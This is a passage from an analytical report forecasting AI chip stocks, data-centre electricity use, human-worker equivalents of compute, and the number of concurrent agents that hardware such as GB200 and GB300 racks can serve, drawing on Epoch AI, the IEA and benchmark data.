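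|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 | |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 | |
| 2026 | 40 | | 49–53 |
| 2027 | 100 | | 123–137 |

The projection for 2025 was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI now estimates for 2024, and he expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled. 2026 is therefore a better test of his growth rate. If the stock was about 42 million in September 2026, it had already passed his projection for December.

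Dean got his growth rate by multiplying two others. He expected computing power per unit of chip area to rise 1.35-fold a year, in line with the historical trend, and the area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold. He argued that production would depend on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. He expected capacity in both to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

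Dean was right about where the limits were. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. His growth rate was too low, and rough figures suggest this was because he made an unnecessary allowance for manufacturing difficulty. Using the midpoint of each estimate, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Its average capacity roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, as Dean expected. Multiplying that doubling by 1.35 gives 2.7, which is also the factor by which sales grew.

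Dean expected processor silicon to limit chip production after 2027, slowing growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If he is right, both his 2.25-fold rate and the 2.5-fold trend need adjusting before they are extended to 2030.

### Who uses the chips

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI's power capacity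 tripled in 2025, but its computing power roughly quadrupled because many of the new chips were Blackwells, such as the GB200.

Epoch AI checked the power-based estimates against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, spending implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents and power implies 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods give 506,000 and 384,000. The 2024 gap is large but falls within the error bars of the spending method, which depends on a guess about how fast spending was rising during the year.

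The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it uses many Amazon and Google chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
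|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lower figure assumes chips take one quarter to install, and the higher one assumes two. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's lab raises the share to between 38% and 51%, using the medians in the table.

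The rest of the chips have many uses. Google and Meta use a large part of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and Google rents chips to other companies. Smaller developers run language models too, and others use chips for video, biology or robotics. A forecaster who assumes that every AI chip runs chatbots or agents will overestimate how many of these systems the hardware can support.

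The leading laboratories' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. Dean expected a similar concentration, with each of the two or three largest developers using 15% to 20% of the total by the end of 2027.

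Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records indicate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

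### From chips to electricity

The same calculation works in reverse, from chips to power. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents and estimated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 12 to 16 million running at the end of 2025 would need 16 to 21 gigawatts at full power. Dean had projected 15 gigawatts for 2025, 29 for 2026 and 62 for 2027.

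Energy agencies forecast electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. If the stock of running chips tripled during 2025, its average over the year was about 60% of its year-end level, which gives 85 to 113 TWh for AI data centres at full power. The research firm Gartner estimated in November 2025 that AI servers would use 93 TWh that year. The two estimates match only if the chips ran close to their rated power. If they averaged half of it, the chip count would imply at most about 57 TWh.

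The best-known projection is in *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics. The report estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. To get this figure, the IEA estimated the number of servers from shipments and typical lifetimes, multiplied that by the power they draw in use, and added storage, networking and cooling. For future years it projected shipments, and in its base case data centres use about 945 TWh in 2030.

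The IEA also made three alternative cases, which diverge most clearly by 2035:

| IEA case | Main assumption | All data centres in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current policies and industry projections | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer supply constraints | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Similar demand, but more efficient hardware, software and buildings | about 970 TWh |
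| Headwinds | Slower adoption and more bottlenecks | about 700 TWh |

The range from 700 to 1,700 TWh has no probability attached to it, and it may be too narrow, because all four cases assume that growth slows well below its current rate. In the base case, electricity use by servers with AI chips grows about 30% a year to 2030. The chip data suggest much faster growth. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while its power capacity tripled, so each unit of computing needed about a quarter less power. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year with the same yearly improvement in efficiency, its power demand would rise about 1.9-fold a year.

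At that rate, AI chips alone would use between 1,200 and 3,200 TWh in 2030. The lower figure assumes that they average half of their rated power, and the higher one assumes full power. Both figures exceed the IEA's base case for all data centres and Gartner's similar November 2025 forecast of 980 TWh for 2030. Either chip sales will slow sharply before 2030 or the energy forecasts are much too low.

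The best reason to expect a slowdown is the amount of spending that continued growth would require. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres and chips will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output, and that it already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. For sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, that spending would have to rise several times over. If spending levelled off, the stock would still grow for some years, because companies would keep adding chips and each dollar would buy more computing power. The IEA's base case fits that path better than it fits the present trend. Delays in connecting data centres to the grid could also slow growth.

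The trend and the energy forecasts are closer over a shorter period. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi and colleagues, 2024) that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which is growth of 13% to 27% a year. The range reflects different assumptions about how many AI servers companies will buy, how heavily they will use them and how they will cool them. Like the IEA's cases, the range has no probability attached.

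Applying the chip trend to the 72% of computing power that is in the United States gives 250 to 650 TWh in 2028 for AI alone, depending on how heavily the chips are used. Ordinary data centres would add to that. Total use would be as low as the bottom of the Berkeley range only if chip growth slowed within two years or chips spent much of their time well below full power.

### Earlier forecasts of internet electricity use

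People have overestimated the electricity needs of computing before. Huber and Mills (1999) claimed in the magazine article *Dig more coal* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy would take half of the grid within a decade. A group at the Berkeley laboratory led by Jonathan Koomey checked the article's inputs and found that the 8% was about eight times too high. Part of the error came from Huber and Mills's assumption that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what they actually used.

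Later forecasts started from better data but underestimated how much efficiency would improve. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that electricity use by American data centres could nearly double in five years, to more than 100 TWh. Koomey later estimated that it had risen by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010. The recession had reduced server purchases, and operators had learned to run several virtual servers on one machine. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that data centres worldwide did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity.

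Forecasters who extrapolated from that flat period then made the opposite mistake and forecast too little growth. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. Its 2024 report estimated that they had used 76 TWh in 2018 and more than twice that in 2023. Companies had by then made many of the easy efficiency improvements, such as moving work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres, and had started to buy AI servers, which draw far more power than ordinary ones. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, but not as fast as sales are growing. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the power needed per unit of computing would have to fall by 60% a year to keep electricity use steady. OpenAI achieved a reduction of roughly 25% in 2025.

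## Converting computing power into human-equivalent workers

Several forecasters have converted computing power into an equivalent number of human workers. They estimate how much output a stock of chips could produce, then divide it by the output that matches one person. Their estimates for a single company range from a few thousand workers to billions.

### Reusing the chips from a training run

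Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Tom Davidson, while a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run this way. He assumed that its training run used 3 × 10^25 operations (FLOP) over 115 days, so OpenAI's chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. GPT-4 needed roughly 10^12 operations to write a token, so the same chips could write 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that everything a person thinks, writes and says amounts to ten tokens a second, a generous figure, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at human speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used similar reasoning in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined that the chips from a training run of around 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

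To apply the method to a future model, a forecaster has to guess what it will cost to run. Suppose the largest run in 2030 takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, so that the developer's chips perform 2.3 × 10^22 operations a second. Suppose also that a person is worth ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. Three assumptions about running costs then give very different workforces:

| Assumption | Workers in 2030 |
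|---|---|
| The cost of a token rises as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| One worker needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain | 23 million |
| The cost of a token stays where it was for GPT-4 | about 6 billion |

Under the top row's assumption, the size of the run makes no difference, because a run ten times as large uses ten times as much hardware but each token also takes ten times as much computation. So far, computation per token has been closer to the bottom row's assumption. Davidson put GPT-4 at 10^12 operations a token, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is between a tenth and six tenths of that. But the number of tokens models write for each task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years, as the tasks themselves became longer, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*.

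The number of copies also depends on how long the training run lasts. If the 2030 run took 200 days instead of 100, the developer would need half as many chips and could run half as many copies.

Critics of the method object that a developer could rent far more chips than it trained on, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid almost every other customer. Defenders reply that rivals would be bidding for the same chips, and that a government with such a system might keep it on its own secure hardware. Competition would limit how many copies one company could run, but it would do little to reduce the world's total, because the rivals would run similar AIs on the chips they won.

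The 2025 figures support the critics. A training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 12 times as many, and rented nearly all of them. The chips used for one training run are therefore closer to a minimum than to a central estimate of the chips a developer has available.

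### Dividing the tokens a company can produce

Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate for OpenAI on tokens instead, and calculated the daily total in two ways. The first used OpenAI's hardware for running models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents. These could perform roughly 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens at GPT-5's compute per token. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for companies that connect their own software to the model gives 20 trillion.

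Epoch AI's blend of the two has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI took Google's reported total of about 35 trillion a day as a sign that the estimate was about the right size. This is weak support, because Google's totals very probably include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, as Epoch AI later pointed out about a newer figure.

A total of 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 80 million workers if converted using the speed of human thought, or 2.4 to 24 million if converted using the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks. Epoch AI combined the two conversions because neither holds for every kind of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than it would take to represent a human translator's thoughts. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

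The estimate applies only to tasks that current models can do, and Epoch AI said that OpenAI could not fill the jobs of 7 million people. The AI is cheap on those tasks, though. Debugging that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100, and the same work would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, makes the same conversion in chip-hours. It uses the prices developers charge and the cost of running an H100 to estimate that half an hour on one H100 matches an hour of expert work, again only on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips could do 960,000 hours of work every hour. Because chips can run day and night, that equals the work of about 2.9 million people on eight-hour days, which is less than half of Epoch AI's median but well inside its interval.

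### One million fast copies

The third calculation comes from the compute forecast for *AI 2027* and covers only the AIs that one leading company uses for its own research. Dean projected that this company would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and would use 6% of them, about a million, to run AI researchers. He estimated from the chips' memory speed that they could run a million copies, each producing 500 words a second. He assumed that people think at ten words a second, so each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person.

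Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people working around the clock, or 150 million working eight hours a day. Dean's own table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is about 2.6 times fewer tokens, equivalent to 58 million eight-hour workers.

The projection depends heavily on the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI researchers make models so much more efficient that the average model the company runs shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its abilities rise from those of an average human researcher to far beyond them. Dean labelled the section containing the 6% share a best guess, not an informed forecast.

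OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Even if that organisation had 10,000 people, Epoch AI's rough figure for the staff of all the frontier laboratories together in 2025, an average of only about 10,000 agents would be running at any moment. Dean's table has 300,000 agents running in the first quarter of 2027.

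### How many tokens make an hour of work

The calculations agree better on tokens than on workers. Chips that could train Grok 4 in 100 days could write 8 to 50 trillion tokens a day at GPT-5's cost, if they ran as efficiently as they do in training. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is 19 trillion, and Dean's headline projection comes to 58 trillion. The number of tokens that count as an hour of human work varies far more:

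| What an hour of work is taken to be | Tokens per hour | Workers from Epoch AI's 19 trillion a day | Workers from Dean's 58 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 52 words a minute | 4,200 | 570 million | 1.7 billion |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | 19,000 | 125 million | 380 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 80 million | 240 million |
| Thinking at 10 words a second (Dean) | 48,000 | 49 million | 150 million |
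| GPT-5 doing software tasks that take a person an hour (Epoch AI) | 100,000 to 1 million | 2.4 to 24 million | 7 to 72 million |

With the same chips and models, Dean's conversion would raise Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI from 7 million workers to 49 million, and the software-task conversion would lower Dean's estimate from 150 million to between 7 and 72 million.

The conversions in the first four rows count a token from an AI as equal to a token of human thought or typing, but there is no particular reason to expect the two to be equal. The software-task figures are better evidence because they start from work that a model completed, but they cover a narrow set of tasks, and other kinds of work may need more or fewer tokens.

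Longer tasks seem to need more tokens for each hour of work. Ord used METR's test results to calculate what GPT-5 costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He got about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 on tasks that take two hours, which is as much as a human software engineer costs. Ord suspects that the prices behind these figures were several times too high for OpenAI's models, but that would raise both figures by the same factor and leave the ninefold difference unchanged. If tokens per hour rose ninefold, Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers would fall below 800,000.

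The conversion is still unsettled. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first put a day's work at about 140 million tokens. A reader then pointed to records from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, in which about eight hours of analysts' work cost $7 to $30 in tokens, or roughly 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The post's revised central estimate is about 12 million tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

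The 12 million tokens include input, which an agent rereads at every step, while the table counts only output. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for each output token when it analysed Meta's usage. At that ratio, 12 million tokens contain about 460,000 output tokens, or 58,000 per hour of work, which is close to Dean's figure. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion output tokens by 460,000 gives 41 million workers, while dividing them by 12 million gives 1.6 million. Mixing the two kinds of count can by itself make a forecast wrong by a factor of 26.

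01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an AI worker writes 100 tokens a second throughout a 40-hour week, and that cloud companies keep half their capacity spare for busy periods. It concludes that all the world's chips could support only 6.8 million AI workers, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated a few months earlier for OpenAI alone.

### What "equivalent" leaves out

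Meta's token use is a reason to doubt that 12 million tokens equal a day of human work. Its employees used an average of about 700 million tokens each in a month. At that rate, the average employee had the help of nearly three full-time AI workers. It is hard to believe that Meta's staff were producing almost four times as much as they would have without AI. Either much of the AI's output was of little use, or a day of useful work takes far more than 12 million tokens.

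Reliability is part of the explanation. In late 2025, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours and 42 minutes. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. If failures were random and easy to spot, a model that succeeds half the time would need two attempts on average, which would halve the number of equivalent workers. But many failures are not random. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest improvement after the first 5 million, so giving it more tokens for a task it can't do is mostly wasteful.

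People also have to find out which attempts failed. METR estimates that in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. At 10%, 7 million AI programmers would need 700,000 people working full time to do this work. Newer models can do longer tasks but still need help. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over six months in 2026 involved at least one human intervention.

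There is also work that AI can't do at all. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the extreme assumption that no task in AI research can substitute for another. AIs do the tasks they can, and people divide their time among the rest. If a laboratory has *L* researchers and AIs can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*) researchers. When AIs can do 80% of the tasks, the others get five times as much human attention as before. The number of AI workers does not appear in the formula because people are the slower part, so in this model progress is the same with 7 million AI workers as with 700 million.

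Epoch AI describes the opposite possibility, in which a company puts most of its AI workers on AI research. Seven million AI workers would outnumber the staff of the frontier laboratories by hundreds to one, and they might speed up the research that produces more of them. The disagreement is about whether abundant AI labour can make up for the tasks that only people do well. OpenAI's records give METR's assumption some support for now. Its researchers used agents more for every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

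The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition avoids converting tokens into workers. It directly tests whether AI can replace a group of workers, but it doesn't measure how many workers the AI is worth.

Even on tasks that AIs do well, a million copies may not get a million times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Some models of AI research assume that progress grows only with the square root of the number of people or AIs working in parallel, so 100 times as many workers make it ten times as fast. Running each copy faster avoids this problem because it adds no one to coordinate with. Dean's million copies at 50 times human speed write as many tokens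 as 50 million copies at human speed, but under the square-root rule they would make about seven times as much progress.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra workers can't supply. Dean therefore kept the share of chips for running AI researchers at 6% and gave 35% to their experiments. More copies of the researchers would have produced more ideas than the company could test.

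## How many agents the chips could run at once

Counting the agents that chips could run avoids the disputed step of converting tokens into human work. It requires a model of how a set of chips serves many sessions at the same time, subject to three physical limits: how many operations the chips can perform per second, how much data they can read from memory per second, and how much text their memory can hold. Which limit a provider reaches first depends on how long the sessions are and how many it runs together.

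### Why providers run sessions in batches

The chips generate each token by reading the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and combining them with the session's text. Reading the weights takes the same time whether it serves one session or five hundred, so providers process sessions in batches that share each read.

Each session needs its own KV cache, the stored results ("keys" and "values") for its text, and the chips have to read that whole cache to generate each of the session's tokens. A bigger batch therefore makes each token cheaper only up to a point. Beyond that, the chips reach the limit of their computing speed, or the caches fill the memory.

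In its May 2026 supply estimate, Epoch AI calculated where that point lies for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips that work as one machine. The rack can perform at most 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from its 13.4 terabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. This reduces memory traffic only a little, because different tokens in a large batch need different weights and together need nearly all of the model's 500 gigabytes.

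### The time a batch takes

Epoch AI's standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Let *B* be the number of sessions in a batch. For each stage of the work, the model calculates the time needed for arithmetic and for memory traffic, and assumes that the stage lasts as long as the slower of the two. This is reasonable because chips can do both at once and one is usually much slower than the other.

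Most of the time spent reading the input goes to arithmetic. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition for every active weight, or 64 billion operations. For 8,000 tokens that is about 5 × 10^14 operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per session. Meanwhile, the rack loads the weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. Writing the 280 megabytes of cache for each session takes almost no time.

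Most of the time spent generating output goes to reading memory. The rack rereads all the weights for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many sessions share the reads. Reading each session's cache 1,000 times adds half a millisecond per session.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Memory traffic (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
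| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |
| Both stages | 1.5 × *B* | 869 + 0.5 × *B* |

The last row matters because providers overlap the stages. While one batch is writing and the arithmetic units are mostly idle, the rack reads the input for the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle then takes the larger of the two totals:

Time per batch = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*)

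The two are equal when *B* is 869. With 100 sessions, memory limits the speed, the cycle takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 sessions, the cycle takes 1.3 seconds and output rises to about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more sessions beyond that doesn't increase total output, so each session gets less. With 2,000 sessions, the cycle takes 3 seconds and each session gets 333 tokens a second instead of 767.

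The crossover is approximate because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic for writing as 0.3 milliseconds per session in one place but uses 0.5 in the combined formula. With 0.3, the crossover would come at about 1,090 sessions.

Longer inputs have a much larger effect on the number of sessions at which a rack runs short of arithmetic. The arithmetic for the weights grows in proportion to input length, but the arithmetic for attention grows with its square. With 25,000 tokens of input, a rack runs short at only 130 sessions. With 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the standard request, the weights take about 11 milliseconds per session, but attention takes 256 times as long as before, or about 75 milliseconds. A request sixteen times as long therefore needs more than 80 times as much arithmetic to read.

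Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the main model's weights from memory. The technique triples the speed of generating tokens at a given batch size but doesn't speed up processing input, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It helps only when memory bandwidth is the limit.

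### Fitting the formulas to measured runs

With all of this included, the formulas put a rack at 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second and the world's GB200 and GB300 chips together at 36 billion. Real systems don't reach their peak specifications, so Epoch AI compared the formulas with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public collection of serving tests. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the tests are vendor-neutral and anyone can reproduce them.

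On average, the uncorrected formulas predicted five times the speed that SemiAnalysis had measured. Epoch AI added three corrections and fitted them to the data. In the fitted formulas, chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each output token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas don't model separately.

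The corrections lower a rack's output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. This cut is much smaller than the fivefold average error because the formulas were less wrong at high throughput. The corrections also make the result less certain, because they extrapolate to a full rack of 72 chips from data whose biggest runs used far fewer.

Epoch AI then multiplied by the number of racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 27,000 with GB200s and 21,000 with GB300s. Dividing the results by 35 tokens a second gives the number of agents:

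| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Agents at 35 tokens a second | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The top row is close to an average request. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the typical query has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand, so the middle row is a better starting point for agents.

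The racks held only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so the total for all chips would be higher. But Kimi K2.6 is probably cheaper to run than the leading closed models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half its price as gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve as K2.6, and the same chips could run only about a quarter as many agents.

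### Agents mostly reread their own text

The bottom row of the table is probably too low for agents, because the calculation treats every request as new. An agent works in many short turns, such as reading a file or running a test, and at each turn it sends the model the whole session again with a little added at the end. If the provider has kept the session's cache, the chips need to process only the new part.

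Most of what agents read is text that has been processed before. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-centre consultancy found in its own September logs that 96% of what its agents sent to Claude Code was earlier conversation being reread. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on AgentX, a collection of real coding-agent traffic, because its older tests used single requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which isn't how agents work.

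Caching removes most of the arithmetic but leaves the memory traffic. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a session of 128,000 tokens. Writing 35 tokens a second means reading that cache 35 times a second, which takes 157 gigabytes a second for each session. At 30% of its peak bandwidth, a rack reads 173 terabytes a second, of which about 18 terabytes are for reading the weights. The remaining 155 terabytes a second are enough for roughly 990 sessions, or 14 per chip instead of four. Speculative decoding would raise the number further.

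Memory capacity is a looser limit in this example. A rack of GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves room after the weights for about 4,500 such sessions, over four times as many as the rack can generate text for at once. The spare room is useful because agents pause while a test or a search runs, and a paused session takes up memory without using bandwidth. A provider can drop the caches of paused sessions, but it has to process their text from the beginning when they resume.

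### Measured agents per chip

In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released AA-AgentPerf, which directly measures how many agents a system can run at once. It replays recorded coding sessions, including their reasoning and tool calls, on a real system and counts how many the system can sustain while meeting targets for output speed and for the delay before the first token. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* restricts the measurement to periods when every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds, so that a system can't score well before its memory fills up.

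The first results were for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists them:

| | GB300 (72-chip rack) | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Concurrent agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

A GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, although the difference in peak arithmetic speed is far smaller. Much of the gap comes from how many chips share one copy of the model's weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so loading the weights leaves about 40 gigabytes per chip for the text of sessions. A GB300 rack spreads the same 800 gigabytes over 72 chips, leaving about 275 gigabytes per chip. Faster memory and faster links between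 chips account for at least some of the rest of the gap.

The older chip would compare much better on a smaller model. A forecaster who applied the 41-fold ratio to all AI work would underestimate the capacity of the millions of Hopper chips still in use, many of which run models that fit comfortably in one server.

The figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt counts only the power that the chip and its memory draw under load. Artificial Analysis measures this power, which works out to about 940 watts for a GB300. An installed chip also needs power for its share of the server. If a GB300 needs as much in total as a GB200, about 2,090 watts, a megawatt of servers would run about 27,500 agents, before accounting for cooling.

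Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia, whose chips lead it. Callahan, in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, thinks the contest over who defines such a measure matters more than who came first. The measurements are still real, but the choice of model and speed target affects the ranking. Nvidia reports an advantage of "up to" 20-fold per megawatt, which it reached at the third of the benchmark's speed tiers. It also reports a large lead at both 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent.

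SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares systems at three levels of speed per user. From the slowest level to the fastest, the number of sessions on the GB300 system falls from about 1,106 to 859 to 381, and the cost per token rises by a factor of more than 2.5. Any estimate of how many agents a chip can run therefore has to specify how fast the agents must be.

SemiAnalysis found that GB300 racks produced up to 2.83 times as much output as GB200 racks when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's May formulas include only speeds, so they allow a gain of at most 1.5 times, from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis attributes the larger gain it measured to the GB300's 50% larger memory, so the May estimate may be too low for GB300s.

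### An index for agent work

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Epoch AI researcher Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to H100-equivalents that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on a workload that resembles a long agent session. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The gap in AgentPerf is 41-fold, so even measures designed for agents differ by a factor of five on older chips. The workloads differ, and the index does not account for how mature each chip's software is.

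In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's records of chip sales. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the capacity for agent work of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounted for half of the peak speed but 73% of the capacity for agent work. Blackwell chips could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak speed as the rest of the stock.

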